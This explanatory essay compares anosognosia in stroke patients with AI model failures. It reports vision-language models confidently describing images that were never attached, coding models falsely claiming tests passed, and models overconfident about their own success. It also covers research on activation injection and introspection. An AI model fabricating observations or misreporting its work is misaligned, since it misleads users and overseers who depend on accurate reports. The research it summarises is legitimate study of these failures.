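A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A separate network, the vision encoder, converts an image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question. If the user forgets to attach the image or the upload fails, the language model receives only the text.

A model asked about a missing image continues the text as usual. In training, a question about an image nearly always came with one, and the right continuation was an answer. So when Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Gemini-3-Pro for the number on a licence plate without attaching an image, it answered BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. They call a confident description of an absent image a *mirage*.

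OpenAI had already measured this problem in August 2025 by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classes 87% of answers from the older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. *Introducing GPT-5* describes the same failures as confident answers about images that did not exist. This description is better because "deceptive" suggests that the model noticed the images were missing and hid this, which cannot be inferred from the answers alone.

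OpenAI trained GPT-5 on similar cases, removing important content, including images, from some requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The fall from 87% to 9% is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to point out a missing chart, but weaker evidence about missing images in general.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to bird photographs, and sent them without images to models that included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

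The answers were detailed and often contradicted each other. GPT-5 described kidney tissue when asked what a microscope slide showed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-4.1 identified an object in the sky as Saturn, Gemini-3-Pro as Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the Moon. Gemini-3-Pro also said there were 98 people in a crowd.

The rates from these two tests are not directly comparable. Asadi and colleagues ran some models with little or no reasoning, and their questions were more varied than OpenAI's. They also used GPT-5 to judge whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other answer as a mirage. That could inflate the rate if some answers were evasive without mentioning an image. Even so, the gap between 9% and more than 60% is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's training solved the problem.

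### Where the answers come from

A model can often answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six existing benchmarks with the pictures or videos removed, then divided each model's accuracy without them by its normal accuracy. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 456 of 1,042 microscopy questions (44%) correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept about 71% of its normal accuracy. Averaged across the benchmarks, each model kept between 70% and 80%.

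These percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much a model can work out from the text. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The microscopy questions have five options, so guessing would give only about 20% accuracy, well below GPT-5.1's 44%.

The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learnt patterns in how the questions were written. This shows that the questions contained clues, but not that the other models used them, since those models had no such training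 on text alone.

A model's score can stay the same without images because the model has found a clue to the answer or because it fails either way. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 13 tasks with and without images. On one task, all three models scored zero in both conditions. On tasks that depended on the image, scores fell by up to 60 percentage points without it. Gemma4-31B still got 100% on a multiple-choice test about volume without images, presumably because the fixed layout of the options revealed the answer.

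Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that a model asked about an image it was never given sometimes answers from the wording alone and sometimes from something like a false picture that it builds in its internal activations. The first resembles Anton's account, in which speech areas answer without input, and the second resembles Goldenberg's, in which the patient mistakes imagery for sight.

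To look for the difference, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They paraphrased each question several times. For some questions, the model gave much the same answer with or without the image under one wording, but under another it said that it could not answer when the image was missing. The probes had to distinguish these two kinds of wording using activations recorded with the image present. On radiology questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-32B-VL, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%.

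On another medical benchmark, Ovis showed almost no gap, with 68% for the probe and 67% for its words. Other probes reached 96% or more on the radiology questions, but this high accuracy is not surprising because they also used activations from the run without an image. Those activations partly reflect the model's answer, and whether that answer was a refusal determined the label.

The main argument for a false picture is that radiology questions contain few clues to their answers. On average, Ovis assigned the correct answer a lower probability after a radiology question than after a bare "What is the answer?", whereas questions from the two other benchmarks raised that probability. If the wording does not point to the right answer, the model may be getting it from somewhere else. But wording can also prompt a stock answer, right or wrong, without anything like a picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues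 call their two-part account a hypothesis, and so far the part about answering from text has much better support.

### How alike are the two failures?

A blind patient who reports a white coat and a model that reports a Texas licence plate both give plausible answers that are not based on sight. White coats are common in hospitals, and many American cars have Texas plates. Both descriptions sound like ordinary reports of something seen, so a listener cannot detect the error without checking.

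But nothing in the model has been damaged, and it can usually describe the photograph if the user attaches it. Asadi and colleagues took a benchmark of university-level problems and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. GPT-5.1 still got 67% of the remaining questions right when it had the images. In microscopy, it got only 15% right after the same filtering. This is below chance, which suggests that it often gave the same wrong answer with or without the image. So models sometimes neglect images they receive, but they don't generally lack vision as a cortically blind patient does.

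The errors also differ in that the patient is wrong about a lasting ability, while the model can process images but is wrong about whether it has received one. The model's failure is therefore more like fabricating an action than overclaiming an ability. A patient may also act on the false belief without being asked what he sees, like the man who wanted the open door opened. The models in these tests described images only in reply to questions that presupposed one.

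Neither OpenAI's test nor the mirage test establishes whether a model would detect the missing image if asked, "Did I attach a picture?" The input contains no image data, so the information is available, and GPT-5's improvement after training suggests that a model can use it. Asadi and colleagues also found that models pointed out missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface.

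Adding the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage, and the models mostly answered as if it were true. When the researchers correctly told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked for its best guess, it reasoned from the question instead, and its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The man with the watch, by contrast, held on to what he had said when the staff told him the truth.

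## When the check of action against intention fails

A paralysed patient who says he has just touched the examiner's hand makes a different error from one who thinks he could touch it if he tried. The first patient has apparently tried to move, failed, and reported success. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of one such patient, CR, who always claimed that her paralysed left arm moved without any problem. When examiners asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with how it had gone.

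Several theories trace this error to the comparator, but they disagree about which part of the process breaks.

### From command to mismatch

Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022), in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe what happens when somebody asks a healthy person to raise an arm:

1. The language areas decode the request and activate the premotor areas, which prepare the motor command.
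2. The premotor areas also activate a representation of how the body's position is about to change. This is the prediction.
3. When the arm moves, nerves carry signals back from it.
4. The brain compares these signals with the prediction. If they differ, the result is a mismatch signal, which tells a person with a newly paralysed arm that something is wrong.

No movement goes exactly as predicted, so the brain has to tolerate small differences. In the models that Preston and Newport (2014), in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, set out to test, the brain uses small mismatches to correct a movement unconsciously. Only a mismatch above some threshold reaches awareness:

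a person notices a failure if |predicted movement − actual movement| > threshold.

Suppose a woman tries to raise her hand 30 cm and notices a mismatch between the intended and actual movement only if it exceeds 5 cm. If the hand rises 28 cm, the mismatch is 2 cm and she notices nothing. If the arm is paralysed, the mismatch is 30 cm, and she should discover the paralysis the first time she tries.

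### Two ways for the check to fail

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman places the fault in forming the intention to move. On this *intention theory*, the comparator itself may work perfectly, but if brain damage stops a patient from forming the intention to move her left arm, she makes no prediction for the arm's stillness to contradict. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* quotes Heilman as writing that without an attempt, "there will be no discord that leads to discovery".

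In the *monitoring theory* of Frith and Blakemore and of Berti, the patient does intend to move her arm, and her brain predicts the movement. When the arm fails to move, the damage prevents her from registering the mismatch, and she might feel that the arm has moved. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* attributes her inability to tell movement from no movement to the failure of monitoring, and her false experience of having moved to the intact prediction.

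With the same imaginary numbers, the theories compare as follows:

| | Predicted | Actual | Mismatch | What the person notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm | 30 cm | 28 cm | 2 cm | Nothing wrong |
| Paralysed arm, aware patient | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm | The arm did not move |
| Intention theory | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | Nothing wrong |
| Monitoring theory | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm | Nothing wrong, and perhaps a feeling of movement |

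In one variant of the monitoring theory, brain injury raises the threshold for detecting errors. Preston and Newport trained healthy people with noisy visual feedback about their own movements, and this made them worse at detecting their errors, so the threshold can evidently shift even in an undamaged brain. But in the example above, it would have to rise from 5 cm to at least 30 cm before a patient overlooked a paralysed arm, and an experiment on healthy people cannot show that a stroke has such a large effect.

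### Patients who still try to move

The two theories make opposite predictions about whether an unaware patient still programmes movements of the paralysed arm. In 2008, Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this by showing patients a false hand in place of their own. Sometimes the patients were told to move the hand themselves, and sometimes they expected somebody else to move it. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it. If they had been unable to see whether the hand was moving, their intention should have made no difference. The results suggest that these patients discount what they see when it conflicts with a movement they meant to make, which fits the monitoring theory.

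Garbarini and colleagues (2012) looked in the healthy hand for traces of the intention to move the paralysed one. When people draw a straight line with one hand and a circle with the other, the two movements interfere and the line bends towards an oval. The researchers asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one at the same time. Beccherle and colleagues report that the paralysed hand drew nothing, but the lines from the healthy hand came out as ovals. This suggests that the patients' brains were programming the circles.

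Accounts differ on what kind of programme this was. Beccherle and colleagues describe the circles as imagined and conclude that these patients can still imagine actions, while *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* treats the result as evidence that the patients programme real movements. The difference matters because a patient who knows she is paralysed can also imagine drawing a circle.

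Brain imaging gives some support to the second interpretation. Formica and colleagues cite a study that scanned patients during a motor task. In those with anosognosia, regions that control movement became active in the intact left hemisphere and in the spared parts of the right. Patients who knew about their paralysis showed less activation, possibly because they try less hard when they know the arm won't move.

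Formica and colleagues' own patient provides weaker evidence. She was a 53-year-old teacher with a left-hemisphere stroke, a paralysed right side and a VATA-M discrepancy of 18. While she watched videos of a moving hand and imagined making the same movements, a brain scan showed activity in both hemispheres, including motor cortex on the damaged side. But she was a single patient with no one to compare her with, and she was asked only to imagine the movements.

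The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. In 2005, Berti and colleagues compared the lesions of patients who had both anosognosia and neglect with those of patients who had neglect alone. According to Formica and colleagues, the lesions overlapped on the dorsal premotor cortex in 94% of the patients with both conditions. Both groups had the inferior parietal damage that typically accompanies neglect, so this damage cannot explain the difference in awareness.

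Premotor areas prepare movements, so damage to them seems at first to fit Heilman's theory just as well. The monitoring theory therefore works only if some of the brain areas that produce intentions still function. Its defenders propose that damage to premotor areas and the insula disrupts monitoring, while nearby regions such as the supplementary motor area continue to programme movements. The results with the ovals and the false hand are consistent with this proposal, but the lesions alone do not establish it, and later studies found damage across a wider network.

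The fault may also extend beyond the paralysed arm. Beccherle and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which patients looked into a mirror and saw the hand of an examiner hidden behind them, positioned where their own hand would be. Patients heard a command through headphones, and the hand either carried it out or did something else. When the hand didn't follow the command, patients with anosognosia had a distorted sense of having controlled it, even when it stood in for their healthy hand. A faulty comparator for the left arm alone could not cause this, which suggests a more general difficulty in checking actions against intentions, at least in some patients.

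### What a motor fault leaves unexplained

Suppose the monitoring theory is right, and a patient feels her arm rise whenever she tries to lift it. She can still see it lying on the blanket. She can't get out of bed, her doctors tell her she has had a stroke, and her family talks about wheelchairs. A broken comparator explains why the feeling of movement misleads her, but not why she trusts it over all the other evidence.

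Showing patients their failed movements rarely convinces them that they are paralysed. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes clinicians who expected it to, but their patients kept insisting that they were not paralysed or that they were moving the limb at that moment. Some gave more elaborate explanations when challenged.

A defender of the theory could reply that the fault recurs. Each attempt to move feels successful, which reinforces the patient's belief, and most people trust direct experience of their own bodies over what a doctor tells them. This seems a good explanation for a patient like CR. It works less well for patients who admit that they did not reach the examiner's hand but still deny any weakness, because the check has evidently worked for them.

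False feelings of movement also did little to distinguish unaware patients from aware ones in Moro and colleagues' tests. If many aware patients have such feelings and recognize them as false, unaware patients must have some further problem.

One possible explanation is that people do not automatically notice a loss of sensation. On the *discovery theory*, which *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* also discusses, a person with no feeling in an arm has to infer from observing herself that something is missing. If brain damage has also impaired her reasoning, she may never do so. Unlike the comparator theories, this theory gives the other evidence a role, but it does not easily explain why a patient remains unaware when her doctor has just shown her the motionless arm.

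The comparator theories are therefore best suited to explaining a false report of a particular movement. They can explain a lasting belief that the arm is healthy only when combined with an account of how patients weigh evidence.

### A word the model did not choose

A coding model that wrongly reports passing tests may have failed in one of two ways, each resembling a failure these theories describe. It may never have issued the command to run the tests, so no result came back to contradict its report. Or it may have issued the command and reported success despite an error message that showed the mismatch. In both cases, the text it is continuing contains a record it could have used to correct the report.

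It is harder to tell whether a model also compares its output with its earlier internal state. A model computes activations for each token, and it can use them when processing later tokens. The activations just before a reply partly represent what the model is about to say. They are something like a record of an intention, but they are useful as a record only if later computation draws on them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic on the company's own models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. He showed a model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Developers call text inserted this way a *prefill*. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically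 answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could get this right just by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an odd reply. To find out whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey altered them. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the forced reply. The text stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept "bread" as its own word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it.

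Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He measured how much less often a model disowned the forced word when he added the pattern for that word. The baseline was either trials with no added pattern or trials with a pattern for some other word, whichever had fewer disavowals. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, adding the pattern after the forced word, at the question about whether it was an accident, did not produce the drop. This is what we would expect if the model's answers depended on a record of what it had been about to say.

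This is the closest known counterpart in a model to the comparator. It also resembles the false-hand experiment, since a record of an intention made both the patients and the models more likely to claim an action as their own. But "bread" did appear in the model's reply, whereas the false hand had not moved. Lindsey's test concerns who produced an output, so a model could pass it every time and still write "I ran the tests" when it had run none.

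A less flattering possibility is that the added pattern made the model represent the sentence as having something to do with bread, so that "bread" seemed a sensible response. Lindsey partly guarded against this by checking that Opus 4.1 could still copy out the sentence correctly. But the model could have copied the words while misrepresenting what they were about.

### Detecting an injected pattern

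In another experiment, Lindsey told models he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to say it detected something before mentioning the injected word, and then name that word correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of the trials with an injection. In 100 trials without one, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything. If half of all trials contain an injection, Opus 4.1 is right about 60% of the time by this strict standard (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20%). A model that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time.

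After an injection of the concept "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections left models absorbed in the concept or producing garbled text. Models without post-training did no better than chance, because they often reported injections that had not happened.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change the result. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into earlier text that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had processed. The model detected 0.3% of the injections by default. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect what a model is inclined to say about itself more than what it can detect.

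### Detecting that something is odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that none of this shows that models monitor their own internal states. Every trial in Lindsey's injected-thought test was either normal or contained an injection, so a model could do well by detecting that something was odd, without being sensitive to changes in its activations as such.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also reported an injection in many of the gaslight trials. When asked to choose between "no intervention", "changed text" and "changed activations", Llama performed near chance and favoured "changed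 activations", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-way test.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that the open models they tested could detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that reports an injected thought about apples may therefore be right that there was an injection but have made up its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did somewhat better. With nine possible concepts, a perfect answer would carry about 3.2 bits of information if each was equally common, and the model's answers carried 1.05 bits, so it recovered some of the content but far from all of it.

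The critique is persuasive about the injected-thought test, although Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model Lindsey used. They also say that their results do not prove that models lack introspection. Their standard is demanding, since it requires a model to represent its own internal state *as* its own state. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

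In the motor theories, a comparator only has to produce a signal when the prediction and the result differ. It does not have to represent that it is comparing them. But it does have to compare the right two things, so a general sense that something is odd would not be enough.

The forced-word test provides stronger evidence on this point. If the models had only been detecting oddity, adding another unnatural pattern should have made them more likely to disown the word. Instead, adding a pattern that matched the word made them accept it. Singh and colleagues' experiments do not cover this test, so there is still a case for a specific comparison, though it rests mainly on one set of experiments with a small number of prompts.

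Simply asking a model whether somebody else wrote part of its reply gives weaker evidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) includes a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that warns of a 50% chance of a prefill and suggests looking for phrases the model would not choose or abrupt changes in style. An outsider who knew the model's style could look for the same things. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues would count a method as introspection only if it was more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

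Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect such injections. The models detected up to 95.5% of them, identified 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training, and raised no false alarms. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because fine-tuning may add a specialized detector instead of revealing a general ability. A specialized detector would still be useful for having a model check its work, but it would have to detect the failures that occur in ordinary use, which do not include injected patterns.

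### Familiarity in place of knowledge

One internal check seems to operate in ordinary use. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that marks a name as familiar and suppresses the answer "I don't know". Lindsey notes that this mechanism appears to work separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the person. A familiar name could therefore suppress "I don't know" even when the model has no relevant facts to retrieve, and the model would then likely make something up.

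Such a check fails differently from the patients' comparator. It may work as training shaped it, but it tests whether the name is familiar, while the user needs to know whether the answer is available. Healthy people take a similar shortcut. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat (1997), who found that people's judgments of how well they will remember something can depend on cues such as familiarity, without direct access to the memory.

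## When failure is noticed but the belief about ability does not change

A patient whose comparator works can notice a failed attempt but still has to decide what it means for the next one. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, quote a stroke patient who could not put on a pair of gloves. The patient claimed to be able to do it, saying "I just could not do it now" and that it would be no problem at home.

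Even a patient who accepts that she has a deficit may not go on believing it. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes a woman with left hemiplegia who insisted that her fingers would move if she tried, and who advised the doctor to step out of the way of her paralysed leg in case it kicked him. After he confronted her repeatedly, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am". Very soon afterwards he asked whether she really believed it, and she said no.

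These patients had the evidence, so a theory of their unawareness has to explain why it did so little to their beliefs.

### Ramachandran's anomaly detector

The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran proposed that the left hemisphere keeps a person's beliefs stable by fitting new information into them, even when it fits badly. In his account, the right hemisphere detects discrepancies too large to absorb and forces a change of view.

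Both jobs are useful. Someone who wakes up with a numb arm should assume that she slept on it, but if the arm still doesn't move by lunchtime, she should stop assuming that it is healthy. In Ramachandran's theory, damage to the right hemisphere prevents the second step, and the left hemisphere keeps explaining away the arm's failure to move.

This would account for the link between anosognosia and right-sided strokes, and for patients who reason well about everything else. But the theory doesn't specify how large an anomaly has to be, or what happens between detecting one and changing a belief. The patient with the gloves had detected the anomaly, so if a detector failed in that case, it failed to force a revision, which is the step that most needs explaining.

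### The two-factor theory

*Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, 2005) applies a general theory of delusions about a single topic to anosognosia for hemiplegia. Another such delusion is Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that impostors have replaced the people close to her. The theory distinguishes what gives rise to a strange belief from why the patient does not reject it.

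The first factor is a deficit that distorts the patient's experience, which in hemiplegia could be the loss of feedback from the paralysed side. The second factor is a failure to reject a hypothesis that is implausible or conflicts with other evidence.

The argument for a second factor is that some people have the first without the delusion. In Moro and colleagues' tests, for example, some patients who were aware of their paralysis also had strange feelings about the paralysed arm. They presumably reject the idea that the arm works because they can see it lying still and have heard what the doctors say.

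The theory can also explain why a patient may hold only one delusion even if she is generally bad at rejecting hypotheses. Her other beliefs are unaffected because no distorted experience supports a false alternative to them.

A patient with Capgras syndrome has acquired a new and bizarre belief, whereas a patient with anosognosia still holds a belief that was true until the stroke, such as "I can lift my left arm." The first factor in anosognosia therefore only has to weaken the evidence against an old belief, rather than create a new one.

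The second factor is the weaker part of the theory. "She keeps the belief because she cannot reject it" nearly repeats what it is supposed to explain. Coltheart and Davies, in *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*, acknowledge that accounts of the theory had described this factor only in the most general terms, and they set out to fill in the details. An independent test would also help. If patients with anosognosia are bad at giving up hypotheses, they should also be bad at it in tasks unrelated to their arms.

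### The riddle experiment

In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) gave word riddles to patients with anosognosia, brain-damaged patients who were aware of their deficits, and healthy people. Each riddle had a series of clues that gradually narrowed down the answer. After every clue, participants proposed a word and rated their confidence in it.

Suppose the answer is "clock" and the first clue is that it has a face. "A person" is a reasonable guess, though nobody should be sure of it yet. The next clue is that it hangs on a wall, so the guess should change.

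The patients with anosognosia were abnormally confident in their answers before they had enough clues. When a new clue contradicted an answer, they often kept it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain this, and all the patients found the right word once they had the decisive last clue.

The riddle result is the best evidence that the trouble with updating extends beyond the body, since a broken comparator for the left arm would not make anyone stick to a wrong guess in a word game. But the parallel is imperfect, because the decisive last clue changed patients' minds about the riddles, while a motionless arm is also decisive evidence and often doesn't change their minds about whether they can move it.

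Vocat and colleagues suggest that poor updating causes anosognosia in combination with losses of movement, bodily sensation or attention, and do not claim that it is enough on its own. These losses could make the evidence about the arm less clear than the last clue of a riddle. The patient's belief that he can lift his arm also comes from a lifetime of doing so, while a guess about a riddle is only a minute old.

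### The Bayesian account

Bayesian models combine the strength of the old belief and the clarity of the new evidence in one formula. Both are expressed as *precision*, the reliability that a person assigns to a belief or an observation. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25.

When the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the rule for updating is

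new belief = old belief + w × (observation − old belief),

where

w = precision of observation / (precision of observation + precision of old belief).

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the person observed and what they expected. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that error enters the new belief. A patient could therefore notice a large error and hardly change his mind, because he gives either too much precision to the old belief or too little to the failure.

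Kirsch and colleagues used patients' confidence ratings as one stand-in for precision. Suppose a man rates his ability to put on gloves at 8 out of 10. He tries, fails, and rates the attempt at 1. If he was equally confident in both ratings, w is 1/2 and his new forecast should be

8 + 1/2 × (1 − 8) = 4.5.

If his confidence was 5 in the first rating and only 1 in the second, w is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, and the new forecast should be

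8 + 1/6 × (1 − 8) ≈ 6.8.

He has seen the same failure in both cases, but in the second he still expects to manage the gloves fairly well.

This explanation has a limit, because a low weight in the formula slows learning without stopping it. If the man in the second example failed ten times and had a confidence of 1 in each observation, his forecast would fall to (5 × 8 + 10 × 1)/(5 + 10) ≈ 3.3. This fits the gradual recovery that most patients make over several weeks. It doesn't fit somebody who denies his paralysis as firmly after the fiftieth failure as after the first. For him, the weight would have to be close to zero, or each failure would have to leave no lasting trace.

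### Three estimates of the same task

Kirsch and colleagues tested the account on 26 patients from seven London stroke wards. All had a paralysed left side after a first stroke in the right hemisphere, and 11 had anosognosia.

The tasks all needed two hands: putting on gloves, buttoning a shirt, and pretending to cut a steak with a knife and fork. The experimenter put the object on a table, 30 cm to the left or right of the patient's midline, and asked how well the patient could do the task in his current state, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well). The patient then had up to a minute to try. Afterwards he rated how well he had done it and immediately forecast again how well he could do it. He also rated his confidence in each estimate from 0 to 5. After at least 20 to 30 minutes, he did the same with a different object on the other side.

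Kirsch and colleagues chose the two positions because of neglect. In Bayesian models, attending to something means giving it more precision, so they expected patients with anosognosia to be worse at noticing and learning from their failures on the left.

Unaware patients' first forecasts were far higher than those of aware patients, much as the diagnosis would suggest. The side made no difference.

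After trying, most of the unaware patients recognized that they had failed, and their ratings dropped. They recognized failure about as well on the left as on the right, which surprised the researchers. Neglect may have mattered less here because the experimenter had drawn the patients' attention to the object.

The sides differed only when patients made their second forecast. On the right, most stayed close to the low rating they had just given and only three raised it, whereas on the left most raised it again. Only three patients gave the same rating for the second forecast as for the attempt, and only two of them seemed to have learnt that they could not do the task.

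So a patient could fail with the gloves on his left, say so, and a moment later predict that he would do much better. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that patients could not apply what they had learnt from one attempt to a more general belief about themselves that also covers other times and places. The patient who expected no trouble at home is an example.

### Confidence or neglect?

To explain the difference between the sides, Kirsch and colleagues compared two versions of the updating formula. The first used the confidence ratings, as in the examples above. The second replaced them with each patient's score on two standard tests of neglect:

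new forecast = first forecast + (rating of attempt − first forecast) / (1 + neglect score).

On the right, neither version's predictions differed significantly from patients' actual forecasts. On the left, the confidence version's predictions did differ significantly, though only just (p = 0.042), while the neglect version's did not. A direct comparison on the left also favoured the neglect version (p = 0.008). Kirsch and colleagues take this to mean that patients cannot report the precision that matters. A patient may say he is sure he failed while his brain gives the failure little weight.

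The scale of the neglect score makes this result hard to interpret. Kirsch and colleagues describe it as running from 0 (no bias) to 100 (maximal bias). With a first forecast of 8 and an attempt rated at 1, the formula then gives:

| Neglect score | Weight on the failure | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.9 |

A score of 5, which is almost no neglect, has the same effect as trusting the old belief five times as much as the failure. Raising the score from 5 to 100 hardly changes the prediction. For nearly anyone with measurable neglect, the formula therefore predicts roughly that the patient will return to his first forecast. Its success on the left shows that many patients came close to doing this, but it doesn't show that worse neglect led to less learning.

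The sample is also small. Eleven unaware patients made one attempt on the left, and ten of them provided complete results for both sides. The difference between the sides was only just significant (p = 0.040). The aware patients could not serve as a comparison for updating, because their first forecasts were so low that they had almost nothing to revise. Healthy people might also discount a single failure in an odd position on a hospital table. Kirsch and colleagues ask for a larger study and stress that false beliefs were present on both sides, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation.

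The finding that most patients noticed their failures is on firmer ground, since it agrees with many earlier observations of emergent awareness.

### Contracts for a coding model

A user can tell a language model explicitly, in the text, that it has failed. Barkan and colleagues first measured overconfidence on single programming tasks, then ran a second experiment that penalized failure and told the models when they had failed.

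Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one short Python task. A correct solution earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model had to state its chance of success. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in its context.

To control the difficulty, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed. They built all 512 possible nine-task sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, adjusting the tasks slightly for two models released later. On average, half the contracts were solvable, so a model would earn nothing by accepting them all or declining them all. A model that could perfectly predict its own success would earn 50 cents per contract.

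The instructions told the model to remember its successes and failures, and explained that if it accepted a contract and failed, it had been overconfident and should be more judicious.

Every model remained overconfident. Even at the ninth contract, each model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective, accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

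A modest fall in stated confidence is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it the weight of ten past tasks, eight solved and two failed. It then solves four contracts and fails four. Its new estimate should be (8 + 4)/(10 + 8) ≈ 67%. If the first estimate had the weight of a hundred tasks, the new one should be (80 + 4)/(100 + 8) ≈ 78%. As with the patients, the right amount of updating depends on how much weight the old belief should get. But these models' first estimates were far too high, so it is hard to see what would justify giving them the weight of a hundred tasks.

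### Why decisions changed more than estimates

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour looks at first like that of patients who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need both hands. Its decisions seemed to take account of its failures, but its stated chances of success barely did. Perhaps it represented its limits in some form that did not affect its self-report.

Barkan and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They found that each model accepted contracts almost only when it stated a chance of success above some threshold. For someone who cares only about average profit, the threshold would be 50%. A *risk-averse* decision-maker sets it higher, because a dollar lost matters more to him than a dollar won.

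A hypothetical model accepts a contract only if it estimates its chance of success at above 81%. It estimates 82%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 90% for five contracts and accepts them all. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by five points, to 77%, 79%, 81%, 83% and 85%, and accepts only two. Its average estimate has fallen from 86% to 81%, but its acceptance rate has fallen from 100% to 40%.

The threshold also gives a measure of risk aversion. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good. If the value of having won a dollar is 1 and the value of having won nothing is 0, then

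p × 1 + (1 − p) × (value of having lost a dollar) = 0.

With p = 80%, the value of a lost dollar is −0.8/0.2 = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. Barkan and colleagues did this calculation for every level of profit and found risk aversion in all the models. Some of this aversion may come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they were not confident of completing.

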